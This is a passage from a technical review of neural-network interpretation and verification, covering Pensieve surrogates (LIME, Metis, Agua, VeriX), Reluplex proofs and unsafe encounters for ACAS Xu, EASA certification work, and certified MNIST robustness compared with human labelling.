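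Dethise and colleagues looked for the inputs that mattered using LIME, a tool that fits a linear formula to a network's behaviour around a single decision. The formula's weights indicate how much each input contributed. Averaged over all decisions and scaled to add up to 1, the weights were 0.377 for the previous bitrate, 0.184 for the buffer and 0.154 for the latest throughput. None of the other 22 inputs had a weight above 0.03. To test this ranking, they replaced those 22 inputs with their average values and ran the network again, and the reward hardly changed.

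They take a small weight to mean that even large changes to an input will probably not change the decision. That is reasonable for a typical decision, but the weight is an average over thousands of decisions, and the input may still be decisive in a few of them. The two highest-ranked download times had weights of only 0.018 each, yet in one of the two cases that Dethise and colleagues checked with a solver in 2021, setting four download times to arbitrary values could change the choice.

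Dethise and colleagues found that throughput had little weight when it was between 1000 and 1600 kbit/s, although one would expect it to matter as much there as elsewhere. They suggest that the network may assume a throughput in this range by default, but they could not confirm it. The buffer may instead account for most of the weight. Around 1200 kbit/s, Pensieve alternates between bitrates of 750 and 1850 kbit/s, and if the buffer mostly determines which comes next, less weight is left for throughput, because the weights are shares of a total. An exact decision map with buffer and throughput as its axes could help settle this. If the buffer decides, the boundary between the two bitrates should stay at nearly the same buffer level throughout the 1000 to 1600 kbit/s range.

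### How Metis turns a network into a tree

LIME explains one decision at a time. Metis, the framework presented in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, instead replaces the whole policy with a surrogate that people can read. For controllers like Pensieve, the surrogate is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs ("is the buffer below 10 seconds?"). Every path through the tree ends at a leaf, which gives an action.

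Metis first lets the network stream films and records each input with the chosen bitrate. A tree trained only on these records would handle its own mistakes poorly, because a wrong bitrate leads to buffer levels that the network would never have reached. So when the tree's choices take it away from situations the network would reach, Metis lets the network take over, adds the network's decisions to the data and trains the tree again. It repeats this until the tree behaves much as the network does.

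Standard training treats every decision as equally important, but a bad choice costs far more when the buffer is almost empty. Metis therefore resamples the data, drawing each recorded state s with a probability proportional to

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward expected from s onwards if the network continues as usual, Q(s, a) is the total if the next action is a, and the minimum is over all actions. Suppose V is 20 with an almost empty buffer and the worst bitrate would lower it to −10, while with a comfortable buffer V is 40 and the worst bitrate would lower it to 35. The gaps are 30 and 5, so the first state appears six times as often in the tree's training data.

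The resulting tree can have up to 1000 leaves. Metis prunes it to 200, which lowers Pensieve's reward by less than 0.6%. An operator can then run the tree instead of the network. On a 1200 kbit/s connection, the tree adds 60 milliseconds to the web page's loading time, compared with more than 9 seconds for the network.

The top two layers of the tree divide the inputs by the previous bitrate, which hand-written streaming algorithms do not do. LIME had ranked the same input first. The Metis team therefore connected the previous bitrate directly to the network's output layer and retrained the network, and the average reward on test recordings rose by 5.1%.

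They also looked into the missing bitrates. On a steady link of 3000 kbit/s, about enough to stream at 2850, Pensieve chose 2850 only 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between 1850 and 4300. Three hand-written algorithms settled on 2850. This is less clearly a fault on a slower link of 1300 kbit/s, where Pensieve earned a reward of 0.983, less than the best hand-written algorithm (1.050) but more than the other two (0.904 and 0.803). The team treated it as a fault and repaired it in the tree by repeating examples of the missing bitrates in the training data until each made up about 1%. The repaired tree earned about 1% more than the network on average.

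### What 84% agreement allows

The tree makes the same decision as the network 84.3% of the time, according to an appendix that the team marks as not peer-reviewed. At that rate, the two would differ on seven or eight chunks of a 48-chunk film.

Suppose an engineer reads in the tree that the player picks 300 kbit/s whenever the buffer is below 5 seconds, and assumes that the network does so too. The tree always follows this rule. The network departs from the tree in 15.7% of all decisions, and in the worst case every one of those departures breaks the rule. If the rule's condition applies to a share c of all decisions, the network is certain to follow it in only

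1 − 0.157/c

of the cases it covers. For a rule that covers half of all decisions this is 69%, and for one that covers a fifth it is 22%. For a rule that covers less than 15.7% the agreement figure guarantees nothing. With 200 leaves, the average leaf covers 0.5% of decisions, so a leaf could be wrong about the network every single time without noticeably changing the overall figure. A weaker rule such as "do not pick 4300" would probably fare better, since many disagreements may be between neighbouring bitrates.

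The small loss of reward is also weak evidence that the tree follows the same rules as the network. Two controllers can perform almost equally well while following different rules, and this tree disagrees with the network on nearly one decision in six.

The Metis team argue that people could easily spot the rare wrong interpretation because the trees are concise. This seems optimistic. A tree with 200 leaves contains 199 questions, and the top four layers, which the team present, contain at most 15. People also judge a rule by whether it fits what they already believe, so they will miss a wrong rule that fits and may mistake a correct but surprising one, like the missing bitrates, for an error.

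A better test is to predict something from the explanation and see whether it happens. The team did this with RouteNet, a network that chooses paths for internet traffic. Metis rates how critical each of RouteNet's link choices is, and the team predicted that leaving a path at a more critical link would lead to a slower alternative. This was true in 72% of 750 comparisons, compared with about half for guessing.

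A verifier can do even better with a tree, because every leaf already has the form of a property. The questions on the way to the leaf set the condition on the input, and the leaf's action sets the condition on the output. If the verifier proves the rule for the network, the 84.3% no longer matters. If it finds a counterexample, that is an input on which the tree misrepresents the network. Most of the 2021 queries about Pensieve took 7 to 13 seconds. At that rate, checking 200 leaves would take 23 to 43 minutes, although a leaf's condition can leave many inputs free and some queries would probably time out.

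An operator who deploys the tree instead of the network doesn't need this check, because a rule read from the tree is exactly true of the tree.

### Explanations in an operator's words

Even a faithful tree can be hard to read. In *Agua*, Patel, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of Gelato, a newer streaming controller. Trustee, a tool that builds on Metis, turned Gelato into a tree with 195 questions, and the pruned version still had 61. *Agua* argues that operators think in terms like "rapidly depleting buffer", which involve several measurements at once.

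Their tool, also called Agua, starts from a list of such concepts, 16 for streaming and 8 for congestion control. A language model drafts the list from a survey article, and an operator can edit it. The language model then describes recorded inputs in words, and a second model rates how closely each description matches each concept. From these ratings, Agua learns to predict the concepts from the controller's internal values. It then learns to predict the controller's output as a weighted sum of the concepts, and the terms of that sum are the explanation.

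The table gives the share of decisions on which each surrogate agreed with the controller, using the pruned trees and the GPT-4o version of Agua.

| Controller | Trustee's tree | Agua |
|---|---|---|
| Gelato (streaming) | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| Aurora (congestion control) | 23.5% | 93.6% |
| Detector of denial-of-service attacks | 97.7% | 100.0% |

A rule read from the tree for Aurora would be almost useless as a description of Aurora, although the same method works well on the other two.

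In the streaming example, an imagined operator wonders why Gelato picks low quality while the buffer is recovering. Agua attributes the choice mainly to "extreme network degradation". Patel and colleagues checked this against the measurements. The time for a 2-second chunk of video to arrive had recently risen from 1 second to 3, and the latest chunk had taken 2. The explanation therefore fits the data and corrects the operator's assumption that the buffer matters most.

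That check was necessary because the agreement figures don't test whether the concepts are named correctly. If someone swapped the labels "stable buffer" and "extreme network degradation" after the models had rated the inputs, Agua's predictions and the 98.3% figure would stay the same, but the explanations would be wrong. Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst, in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, object that Agua assumes its list of concepts captures all of the controller's reasoning but offers no way to verify this, so an explanation can look plausible and still be incomplete. For image networks, Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that any simplification made for readability loses some faithfulness.

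### Explanations that come with a proof

A verifier can also produce the explanation itself. In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) define an explanation of a prediction as a set of input features such that, if they keep their exact values, changing the other features by up to ε each cannot change the prediction. An explanation is optimal if none of its features can be left out.

The VeriX tool goes through the features one at a time. It uses the verifier to check whether the prediction can change when the current feature and all those already found irrelevant vary by up to ε. If the prediction cannot change, VeriX marks the feature as irrelevant. If it can, VeriX adds the feature to the explanation and keeps the counterexample to illustrate why the feature matters.

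The two-input version of the toy video player scores high quality as ReLU(t − 2) + ReLU(b/2 − 5), where t is the throughput and b is the seconds of video in the buffer, and low quality as 3. At t = 5 and b = 17, high quality has the higher score, 6.5. With ε = 3, if VeriX checks throughput first, the worst case is t = 2, where high quality still scores 3.5, so throughput is irrelevant. When the buffer may vary as well, high quality scores only 2 at t = 2 and b = 14, which is below low quality's score, so the explanation is the buffer alone. If VeriX checks the buffer first, the same reasoning makes the buffer irrelevant and the explanation is throughput alone.

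Both explanations are correct and optimal, but they name opposite inputs. The proof behind the first shows only that throughput can vary by 3 Mbit/s while the buffer stays at exactly 17 seconds, but someone who saw only that explanation might conclude that the player ignores throughput.

VeriX first checks the features that change the network's confidence least when altered, because this tends to give smaller explanations. For handwritten digits with ε = 5%, explanations averaged 181 pixels, compared with 294 when the order was random. In one example, the explanation for a "2" includes pixels from the black background as well as from the white strokes that a person would probably point to. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of the background pixels must stay black to rule out a "0" or a "3". For a "1", the stored counterexamples include pictures that the network reads as "8", "5" or "2".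 Few people would have thought to write down a property saying that the black background matters to the network.

The number of pixels that appear irrelevant depends heavily on ε. For one picture of a "0", every pixel was irrelevant at 1%, but far fewer were at 100%. The comparisons on traffic signs used an ε of 0.5%, which is about one step on a brightness scale with 256 levels. If a sign's surroundings appear irrelevant at this ε, a driver might conclude that the network uses only the sign, but the proof does not cover larger changes, such as snow behind the sign.

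Wu and colleagues seem to conclude too much from their explanations of a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway. With ε at 5%, the explanations mark the painted lines and also an empty area near the bottom of the picture. They take this to suggest that modest changes, such as different brightness in different weather, will not compromise taxiing. But the weather changes every pixel, and the proof holds the pixels in the explanation fixed. If the explanation is optimal, then for each of its pixels, some combination of changes within 5% to that pixel and the pixels outside the explanation moves the estimate further than allowed.

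A label of "irrelevant" is more reliable than one of "relevant", because the explanation also includes any pixel for which the verifier returns "unknown". With a faster, incomplete verifier, the average explanation of a digit grew from 181 to 331 pixels, so many of those pixels were there only because the verifier had failed to prove them irrelevant.

Explanations without proofs can fail when tested. Anchors, an earlier tool, selects the parts of a picture that should almost suffice for the prediction. Wu and colleagues kept those parts and replaced the rest with other pictures, 1000 times for each explanation. The prediction stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs. In one case, it changed from "keep right" to "yield" with 99.92% confidence. They list VeriX's explanations as 100% robust in the same comparison, but that figure refers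 to changes of at most 5% or 0.5%, and nothing guarantees that the predictions would stay the same with a new background.

### From a surprise to a property

The toy player with two inputs has a fault that each kind of evidence can miss. With 17 seconds in the buffer, it picks high quality even on a dead connection. If the recordings contain no dead connection with that much video buffered, a tree trained on them may include the rule "below 2 Mbit/s, pick low" and still agree with the player on every recorded decision. The verified explanation at t = 5 is exact, but it covers only throughputs from 2 to 8. A verifier would immediately refute "if t is 0, pick low" over all buffer levels, but only if someone thought to check that rule. Surrogates are useful for suggesting properties to check because they describe the whole policy, and their errors do little harm if a verifier then checks each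 suggestion on the network itself.

An engineer who turns a surprising behavior into a property must decide whether the property should describe what the network does or state what it should do. Pensieve, for example, switches between bitrates of 1850 and 4300 kbit/s on a steady 3000 kbit/s link. To learn how general this behavior is, an engineer could use the verifier to try to prove that 2850 is never the most probable bitrate when all eight throughput measurements lie between 2900 and 3100. This property describes the network, as does the one about the 1200 kbit/s bitrate proven in 2021, which replaced what Dethise and colleagues call an educated guess. An engineer who considers the switching a fault would write nearly the opposite property, requiring 2850 to be the most probable bitrate under the same condition when the previous bitrate was 2850 and the buffer holds 10 to 30 seconds.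 If the description is proven, the requirement fails on every input it covers. Readers who are told only that a property was "verified" therefore need to know whether it is a description or a requirement.

Concepts have to be translated back into numerical conditions before a verifier can use them. For example, Agua's "extreme network degradation" might become "each of the last three chunks took longer to arrive than it takes to play". The engineer then has to choose the number of chunks, here three, and the buffer level below which the property requires low quality. The engineer can check both choices against the recorded cases that Agua labelled with the concept.

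In 2019, Dethise and colleagues wanted to find small input changes that cause large changes in the decision, but considered the input space too large to explore. The robustness queries in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* later searched for such changes and found the radio controller's jump from 3 units to 29. The 2019 study also proposed that a controller should settle when the connection is steady. Such a property is worth writing down even if the current network fails it, because a verifier can check it again after every retraining, whereas each new network needs a new tree and someone to read it.

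## Aircraft collision avoidance: proven properties and unsafe encounters

A collision-avoidance system is meant to keep two aircraft apart, a simpler purpose than that of a streaming or congestion controller. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of neural networks trained for this purpose. Those proofs are correct, but Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, also correctly found encounters in which the same networks guide one aircraft dangerously close to another.

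### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores in less than 3 megabytes. The system receives seven inputs:

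- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder;
- the direction in which the intruder lies, measured from the nose of the aircraft that carries the system (the ownship);
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's;
- the speed of each aircraft;
- the time until the two lose their vertical separation;
- the previous advisory.

The last two inputs select the network. Nine values for the time, from 0 to 100 seconds, and five possible previous advisories give 45 networks. Each network has 300 ReLU units and receives the other five inputs. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. Unlike Pensieve, the system chooses the option with the lowest score.

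These networks are an early prototype. Neither the proofs nor the collisions apply to the lookup table or to later versions of ACAS Xu.

### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities, to handle ReLU units. It treats each unit's total input and its output as separate variables, which can temporarily violate the ReLU function that relates them.

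Suppose Reluplex has to find a throughput t between 0 and 10 Mbit/s at which the toy player's score for high quality, ReLU(t − 2), is at least 3. It might start from t = 0, where the total is −2 and the output is 0. The output is too low, so the search raises it to 3. The output no longer equals the ReLU of the total, so the search raises the total to 3 as well. This moves t to 5, which is a solution, and the search has reached it without treating "unit on" and "unit off" as separate cases. Reluplex splits a unit into these two cases only after repairing it five times.

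On the aircraft networks, Reluplex often needed to split only about a tenth of the units to settle all the others. Of eight simple queries, Gurobi finished three within four hours, and Reluplex finished all eight. Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors are not a guarantee.

### Ten properties and their outcomes

Katz and colleagues illustrate what they expected of the networks with a map of a head-on encounter, coloured by the best advisory for each position of the intruder. The advice should be consistent within each of the map's few large regions of colour, but the map comes from a finite number of samples, so a wrong advisory could lie between them. The researchers therefore set out to prove three kinds of property: that the system gives no unnecessary turn advisories, no inconsistent advice within a region,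 and no strong turn advisories when plenty of time remains before the aircraft lose vertical separation. They thank an official of the US Federal Aviation Administration for comments, but they do not report that pilots or air traffic controllers reviewed the properties.

In the table, "undecided" means that Reluplex ran out of time.

| Property | Situation, as described | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
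| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder | Clear of conflict scores at most 1500 | Holds on 41 networks, undecided on 4 |
| 2 | The same, after a turn advisory | Clear of conflict does not score worst | Holds on 1, violated on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead, approaching | Not clear of conflict | Holds on 42 |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, flying away more slowly | Not clear of conflict | Holds on 42 |
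| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Holds on 1 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict | Holds on 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Undecided on 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, after weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | Violated on 1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, after weak right | Strong left | Holds on 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | Holds on 1 |

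The five undecided cases probably reflect the limits of 2017 software. The winner of the 2026 verifier competition settled all 186 cases for these networks, which is the total from checking the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each.

For property 8, Katz and colleagues could compare the counterexample with the lookup table, which gave different advice from the network. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to fix it by retraining the network. For property 2, they decided instead that the expectation was wrong, not the networks.

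### A good score and the advice given

Property 1 concerns an intruder at least 55,948 feet (17 km) away that flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 1,145 or more. Katz and colleagues proved for 41 networks that clear of conflict then scores at most 1500. This does not guarantee that the networks advise clear of conflict, the expected advice for a distant, slow intruder, because the advice is whichever of five options scores lowest and the property limits only one score. For example, if clear of conflict scores 1400 and every turn scores 1300, the property holds but the network advises a turn. The property can also fail when the network gives the expected advice, as when clear of conflict scores 1600 and every turn scores 1700.

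Property 2 compares the scores over the same range of inputs, for the 36 networks used after a turn advisory. On 35 of them, Reluplex found an input for which clear of conflict has the worst score. Since property 1 was undecided on only four networks, at least 31 networks have both a proof that the clear-of-conflict score is below the threshold and a counterexample in which every turn scores better than clear of conflict.

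Katz and colleagues call this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. They do not say who made that judgement. The bias explains why weak left might score best after an earlier weak left, but not why clear of conflict would score worse than strong right. How long the bias lasts also matters, because an aircraft that keeps repeating weak left flies a full circle every four minutes, and a property of a single decision cannot limit how many times the advisory repeats.

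In their introduction, Katz and colleagues write that they proved the system always advises clear of conflict if the intruder is sufficiently far away. That describes properties 6 and 10, which they checked on one network each. The claim does not hold for the networks in general, because the counterexamples to property 2 lie close to the edge of the system's range. Even property 6 is narrower than its description, since it covers only intruders that are at least 40 degrees off the ownship's nose and fly in almost exactly the opposite direction.

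### The last second before two aircraft meet

Property 3 does guarantee that the network advises a turn, because it rules out clear of conflict, the only other advisory. It applies when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, at a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the ownship flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The two aircraft therefore meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship about 20 feet sideways in that time, so if both are at the same altitude, they will pass within 200 feet of each other whatever the network advises. Without these figures, "directly ahead and approaching" suggests an encounter in which a turn could still help.

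Of the 42 networks, 32 cover cases where at least 5 seconds remain before the aircraft lose vertical separation. The aircraft will have passed each other by then, so the turn is unnecessary unless the altitude data are wrong. The proof confirms that the networks behave consistently in this region, but their advice can rarely affect whether the aircraft collide.

Property 5 has a similar problem. It covers distances of 250 to 400 feet with no vertical separation left, and Bak and Tran count anything below 500 feet in that situation as a near mid-air collision. The property therefore applies only to the advice the network gives after failing at its main task.

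Katz and colleagues knew they had not proved that the system avoids collisions. They left that proof to future work, which would combine Reluplex with an existing analysis of the lookup table.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove that no encounter that begins outside the system's range of 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) ends in a near mid-air collision. This is a property of the closed loop. They made the task easier with some favourable assumptions:

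- the intruder flies straight ahead at constant speed;
- the ownship also keeps its speed, and follows a new advisory exactly and immediately every second;
- the sensors make no errors.

A proof under these assumptions would not cover most real flights. A collision under them is still serious, because a system that has to cope with noisy sensors and turning intruders should at least avoid collisions when the sensors are noise-free and the intruder flies straight. With whiRL, by contrast, people could rely on the proofs but had to check the counterexamples.

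Bak and Tran round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. Each network then gives one advisory per grid cell, and running the network is enough to find it, however large the network is. They divide all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups by the ownship's position and heading, both aircraft's speeds, the last advisory, and whether the vertical separation is changing.

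For each group, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. If the last advisory was weak left, for example, the ownship's heading was 1.5 degrees further to the right. They then run the networks on the grid cells that cover those earlier positions. If no network advises weak left there, no flight can reach the collision this way, and the search drops that branch. Otherwise, the search goes back another second. If a branch gets beyond 60,760 feet, it describes a complete encounter from a permitted start to a collision.

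Rounding can change the advice, so this encounter may not be possible with the original networks. Bak and Tran therefore replay it without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, Bak and Tran make the grid finer and search again.

### The unsafe encounters

The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred with the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four such collisions in detail.

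In one unsafe encounter, a slow ownship meets a fast intruder. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might solve this. Bak and Tran also suggest adding a "do not turn" advisory, since the "clear of conflict" advisory leaves the aircraft free to manoeuvre.

The system's behavior is harder to justify in another encounter, where a fast intruder approaches from behind. The ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path, but the system turns it back into that path.

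The other two encounters show that the problem is not limited to slow aircraft with fast intruders. In one, the ownship flies at 964 feet per second and the aircraft start 75 seconds before they lose vertical separation. In the other, which lasts 159 seconds, the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before that collision, the advice switches from weak left to strong right, just as the input for the intruder's direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean "directly behind", and Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. This is another example of the embedding gap. A robustness proof for small changes in the input would miss it, because −180 and 180 are as far apart as two values of that input can be.

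Random simulation finds such cases only occasionally. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each, the number developers had used to assess the networks, with starting conditions drawn evenly from the whole operating range. A batch contained 17 collisions on average when the aircraft flew at the same altitude, but it took about 14 batches to find one collision when they started at different altitudes. In the collisions that started at different altitudes, the ownship never flew faster than 343 feet per second, so the simulations missed the kind of encounter in which it flies at 964 feet per second.

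Bak and Tran proved safety for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but this is faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof would not help most drones. The proof also applies only to the version with rounded inputs. An operator could install the rounding as part of the system, which would make the networks behave like a large lookup table again. The analysis checks the distance only once per second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second. Bak and Tran note that covering the time between checks would require enlarging the sets of positions.

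Speed also matters in interpreting an earlier result, in which other researchers proved a similar but simpler system safe with the ownship at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. At those speeds, Bak and Tran also proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe, in about a minute. Someone told only that the closed loop had been proven safe would not know which speeds the proof covered.

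### The expectation that nobody had written down

The collisions are consistent with the earlier proofs, because each proof limits only one answer from one network for a stated range of inputs. None of the proven properties covers a slow aircraft being overtaken by a much faster one. Widening the ranges alone would not rule out collisions, because a network required to turn could still advise left one second and right the next, and none of the ten properties limits where the aircraft ends up.

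People expect an aircraft that follows the advice to stay at least 500 feet from the intruder until they have passed each other. No system can guarantee this against a faster intruder that is trying to collide, so the expectation has to limit what the intruder may do. A weaker expectation is that the system never causes a near collision that would not have happened without it. The encounter in which the ownship turns back into the intruder's path violates this too. Developers commonly assess such systems by comparing the number of near collisions in simulations with and without them. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions.

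*Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to convolutional networks, still cites the method's success on ACAS Xu as a sign that it could verify real-world networks. That success is fair evidence of what the solver can handle, but not that the aircraft stay apart.

### Validating requirements for a bearing monitor

The guidelines for developing aircraft systems, ARP4754 (ED-79 in Europe), distinguish validation, which establishes that the requirements are correct and complete, from verification, which establishes that the implementation meets them. Proving property 3 is verification, while noticing that the property applies only when the aircraft are less than a second apart is validation and requires someone who knows how quickly an aircraft can turn.

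The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied how proofs could support certification in the ForMuLA project, which ended with a report in April 2023. Their example was a neural network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment. According to EASA, maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so a wrong estimate would not steer an aircraft.

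Engineers would expect that worse signs of wear never raise this estimate (monotonicity) and that small measurement errors hardly change it (stability). Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) wrote requirements of this kind as mathematical properties in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. Darren Cofer, one of the four authors, also presented ForMuLA for Collins.

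Kirov and colleagues thank Eric DeWind and David Larsen for the bearing data and for feedback on the estimator, which is not the same as a review of the properties. EASA's summary of the project does not mention such a review. It would be useful to know whether a bearing specialist approved each inequality. For instance, if a damaged bearing's vibration can fall for a while as rough edges wear smooth, a monotonicity property would require the network to rate the bearing as no worse than before. A verifier cannot determine whether that requirement is right, because the answer depends on how bearings behave.

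The proofs also cover less than the requirements. Kirov and colleagues wanted properties that hold for all inputs, but to make verification practical they checked local versions around the test data points, combining proof attempts with simulations that search for violations. They leave it to future work to show how well the local properties represent the global ones, so a proof means only that the network behaves as required for bearings close to those in the test set.

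The word "robustness" can also cause confusion. In slides about the project, Cofer (2023) uses it for how a system responds to inputs near the boundary of its intended operating conditions, and compares this with the tests for abnormal inputs in conventional aviation software. Verification researchers usually mean something closer to what Kirov and colleagues call stability. An engineer and a verification researcher could therefore agree that "robustness was verified" while meaning different properties.

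EASA concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and "compliance with intended behaviours", but that the tools need to scale better. Assessing compliance depends on someone having written down the intended behaviours correctly. ACAS Xu is also a test case for regulators, as one of three applications in EASA's research project on approving machine learning.

### Where the rules stand in 2026

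EASA has developed its approach in a series of concept papers, which are non-binding guidance. Issue 2 covers machine learning that assists people or works with them under their oversight. EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 3 for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and more highly automated systems that may operate with no human user present.

Binding rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as a response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*,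 base this work on Issue 2 of the concept paper, which predates the guidance on reinforcement learning.

Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning, numbered ED-324 by the European standards body EUROCAE and ARP6983 by its American counterpart, SAE International. A draft went out for consultation in August 2025, when the committee still aimed to publish in June 2026 (Jahn, 2025). In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Developers already have a general duty to validate requirements, which includes showing that a network's properties are the right ones, but this standard's guidance on how to do that for a trained network is not yet final. A supplement on reinforcement learning, the method used to train Pensieve and Aurora, is due in June 2027.

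## Certified image and text classifiers compared with human judgement

The right label for a picture or sentence is whatever people would say it is. Whether a picture shows a 3 or a 5, or whether a sentence is a medical question, can't be calculated the way an engineer calculates whether two aircraft will pass too close to each other. A proof about a classifier therefore rests on an assumption about how people would label its inputs, and researchers can test that assumption by asking people.

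### What a robustness certificate assumes

The usual proof about an image classifier f concerns one picture x and a distance ε. It establishes that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

A classifier has certified robustness at an input x if a verifier proves that every input within distance ε of x gets the same label as x. For pictures, the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel, written ℓ∞. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With ε = 0.1, each of the 784 pixels may change by up to 0.1, independently of the others. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

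A person labelled only x, out of the infinitely many pictures the proof covers. Calling the classifier's constant answer correct assumes that people would give all the other pictures the same label as x. If people would read one of them as a different digit, the proof guarantees that the classifier mislabels it.

### Forty people look inside the certified distance

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption on MNIST by looking for changes within ε that alter a person's answer but not the classifier's. Most attacks on classifiers do the reverse, looking for a small change that alters the classifier's answer but not a person's.

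Their automatic method starts from a test digit and searches the training data for a similar-looking example of a different digit. It may rotate that example by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, slant it or resize it, since none of this should change which digit people see. It then moves each pixel value in the original towards the example's, by at most ε. They also built an image editor that enforces the same limit, and one of the researchers used it to alter 50 randomly chosen digits by hand.

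Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of those who saw the picture chose the same new digit.

| Largest change per pixel | Method | Pictures that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automatic | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automatic | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

People labelled the unaltered digits reliably. All of them agreed on 98 out of 100, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two. The labels for the altered digits are less certain. Forty people made about 2,000 judgements of altered pictures, and the study describes roughly 400 such pictures, so each picture probably got about five labels. With five labels, at least four people have to agree to reach 70% agreement.

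Tramèr and colleagues then ran a classifier that Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019 with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits, as expected from its certificate. It agreed with the people on 63% of those digits (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the digits altered by hand.

A user who reads "87% certified accuracy" would probably expect the classifier to label 87% of digits correctly even after an attacker changes them within the limit. The proof is correct, but it measures accuracy against the original labels, which people no longer accept for many of the changed pictures.

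The 63% and 12% agreement rates depend very little on this classifier. People relabelled 37% and 88% of the pictures, so any classifier that never changed its answer would agree with them on about 63% and 12%. The result is mainly about ε = 0.4 on MNIST, and it would apply to any other classifier certified on the same digits at that distance.

### Why a larger ε can make the match worse

A proof for ε = 0.4 covers every picture that a proof for 0.3 covers and many more, so it is logically stronger. A comparison by certified distance would rank the classifier with this proof higher. But for each picture there is a smallest change that makes people see another digit, whose size Tramèr and colleagues call ε*(x). Once ε exceeds ε*(x), the proof covers a picture with a different correct label, and a classifier can get the certificate only by mislabelling that picture.

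On MNIST, a perturbation of ε = 0.5 can move every pixel to 0.5, which turns any digit into the same uniform grey square. No classifier could have certificates at that distance for both a 3 and a 5, because it would have to give the square both labels. At ε = 0.4, a white stroke can fade to 0.6 and a new stroke can appear on the black background at 0.4. A classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white would still give the same label, since MNIST digits consist almost entirely of black and white pixels, but a person would see the faded stroke and the new one and may read a different digit.

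This also helps to explain why such classifiers do well on ordinary tests. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a small mathematical example. The true label depends only on whether one feature is +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, +1 or −1, has little to do with the label in general but nearly always agrees with it in the cleaned-up training data. A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate on those data, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature is enough to alter the true label, and the classifier's answer stays the same. They suggest that the number of pixels brighter than one half plays a similar role for the digit 8 in MNIST.

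The team trained several image classifiers to withstand changes of increasing size. Networks trained at ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 scored 0%, 6%, 92% and 93% on the usual measure, accuracy under attack with ε = 0.3. But their agreement with people on the relabelled pictures fell as the changes used in training grew. In a separate comparison on the relabelled pictures with ε = 0.3, a network without this training agreed with people on 33% of them, and a published network trained at 0.3 agreed on none.

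### Choosing a smaller or better distance

Choosing a smaller ε solves this problem. If ε is below ε*(x), people give every picture in the region the same label, and the certificate proves that the classifier does too. The test with people shows how small ε must be. Whether people relabel a picture doesn't depend on the classifier, so one study per data set could set a limit for everyone who certifies classifiers on it. For MNIST, the limit would have to be below 0.3.

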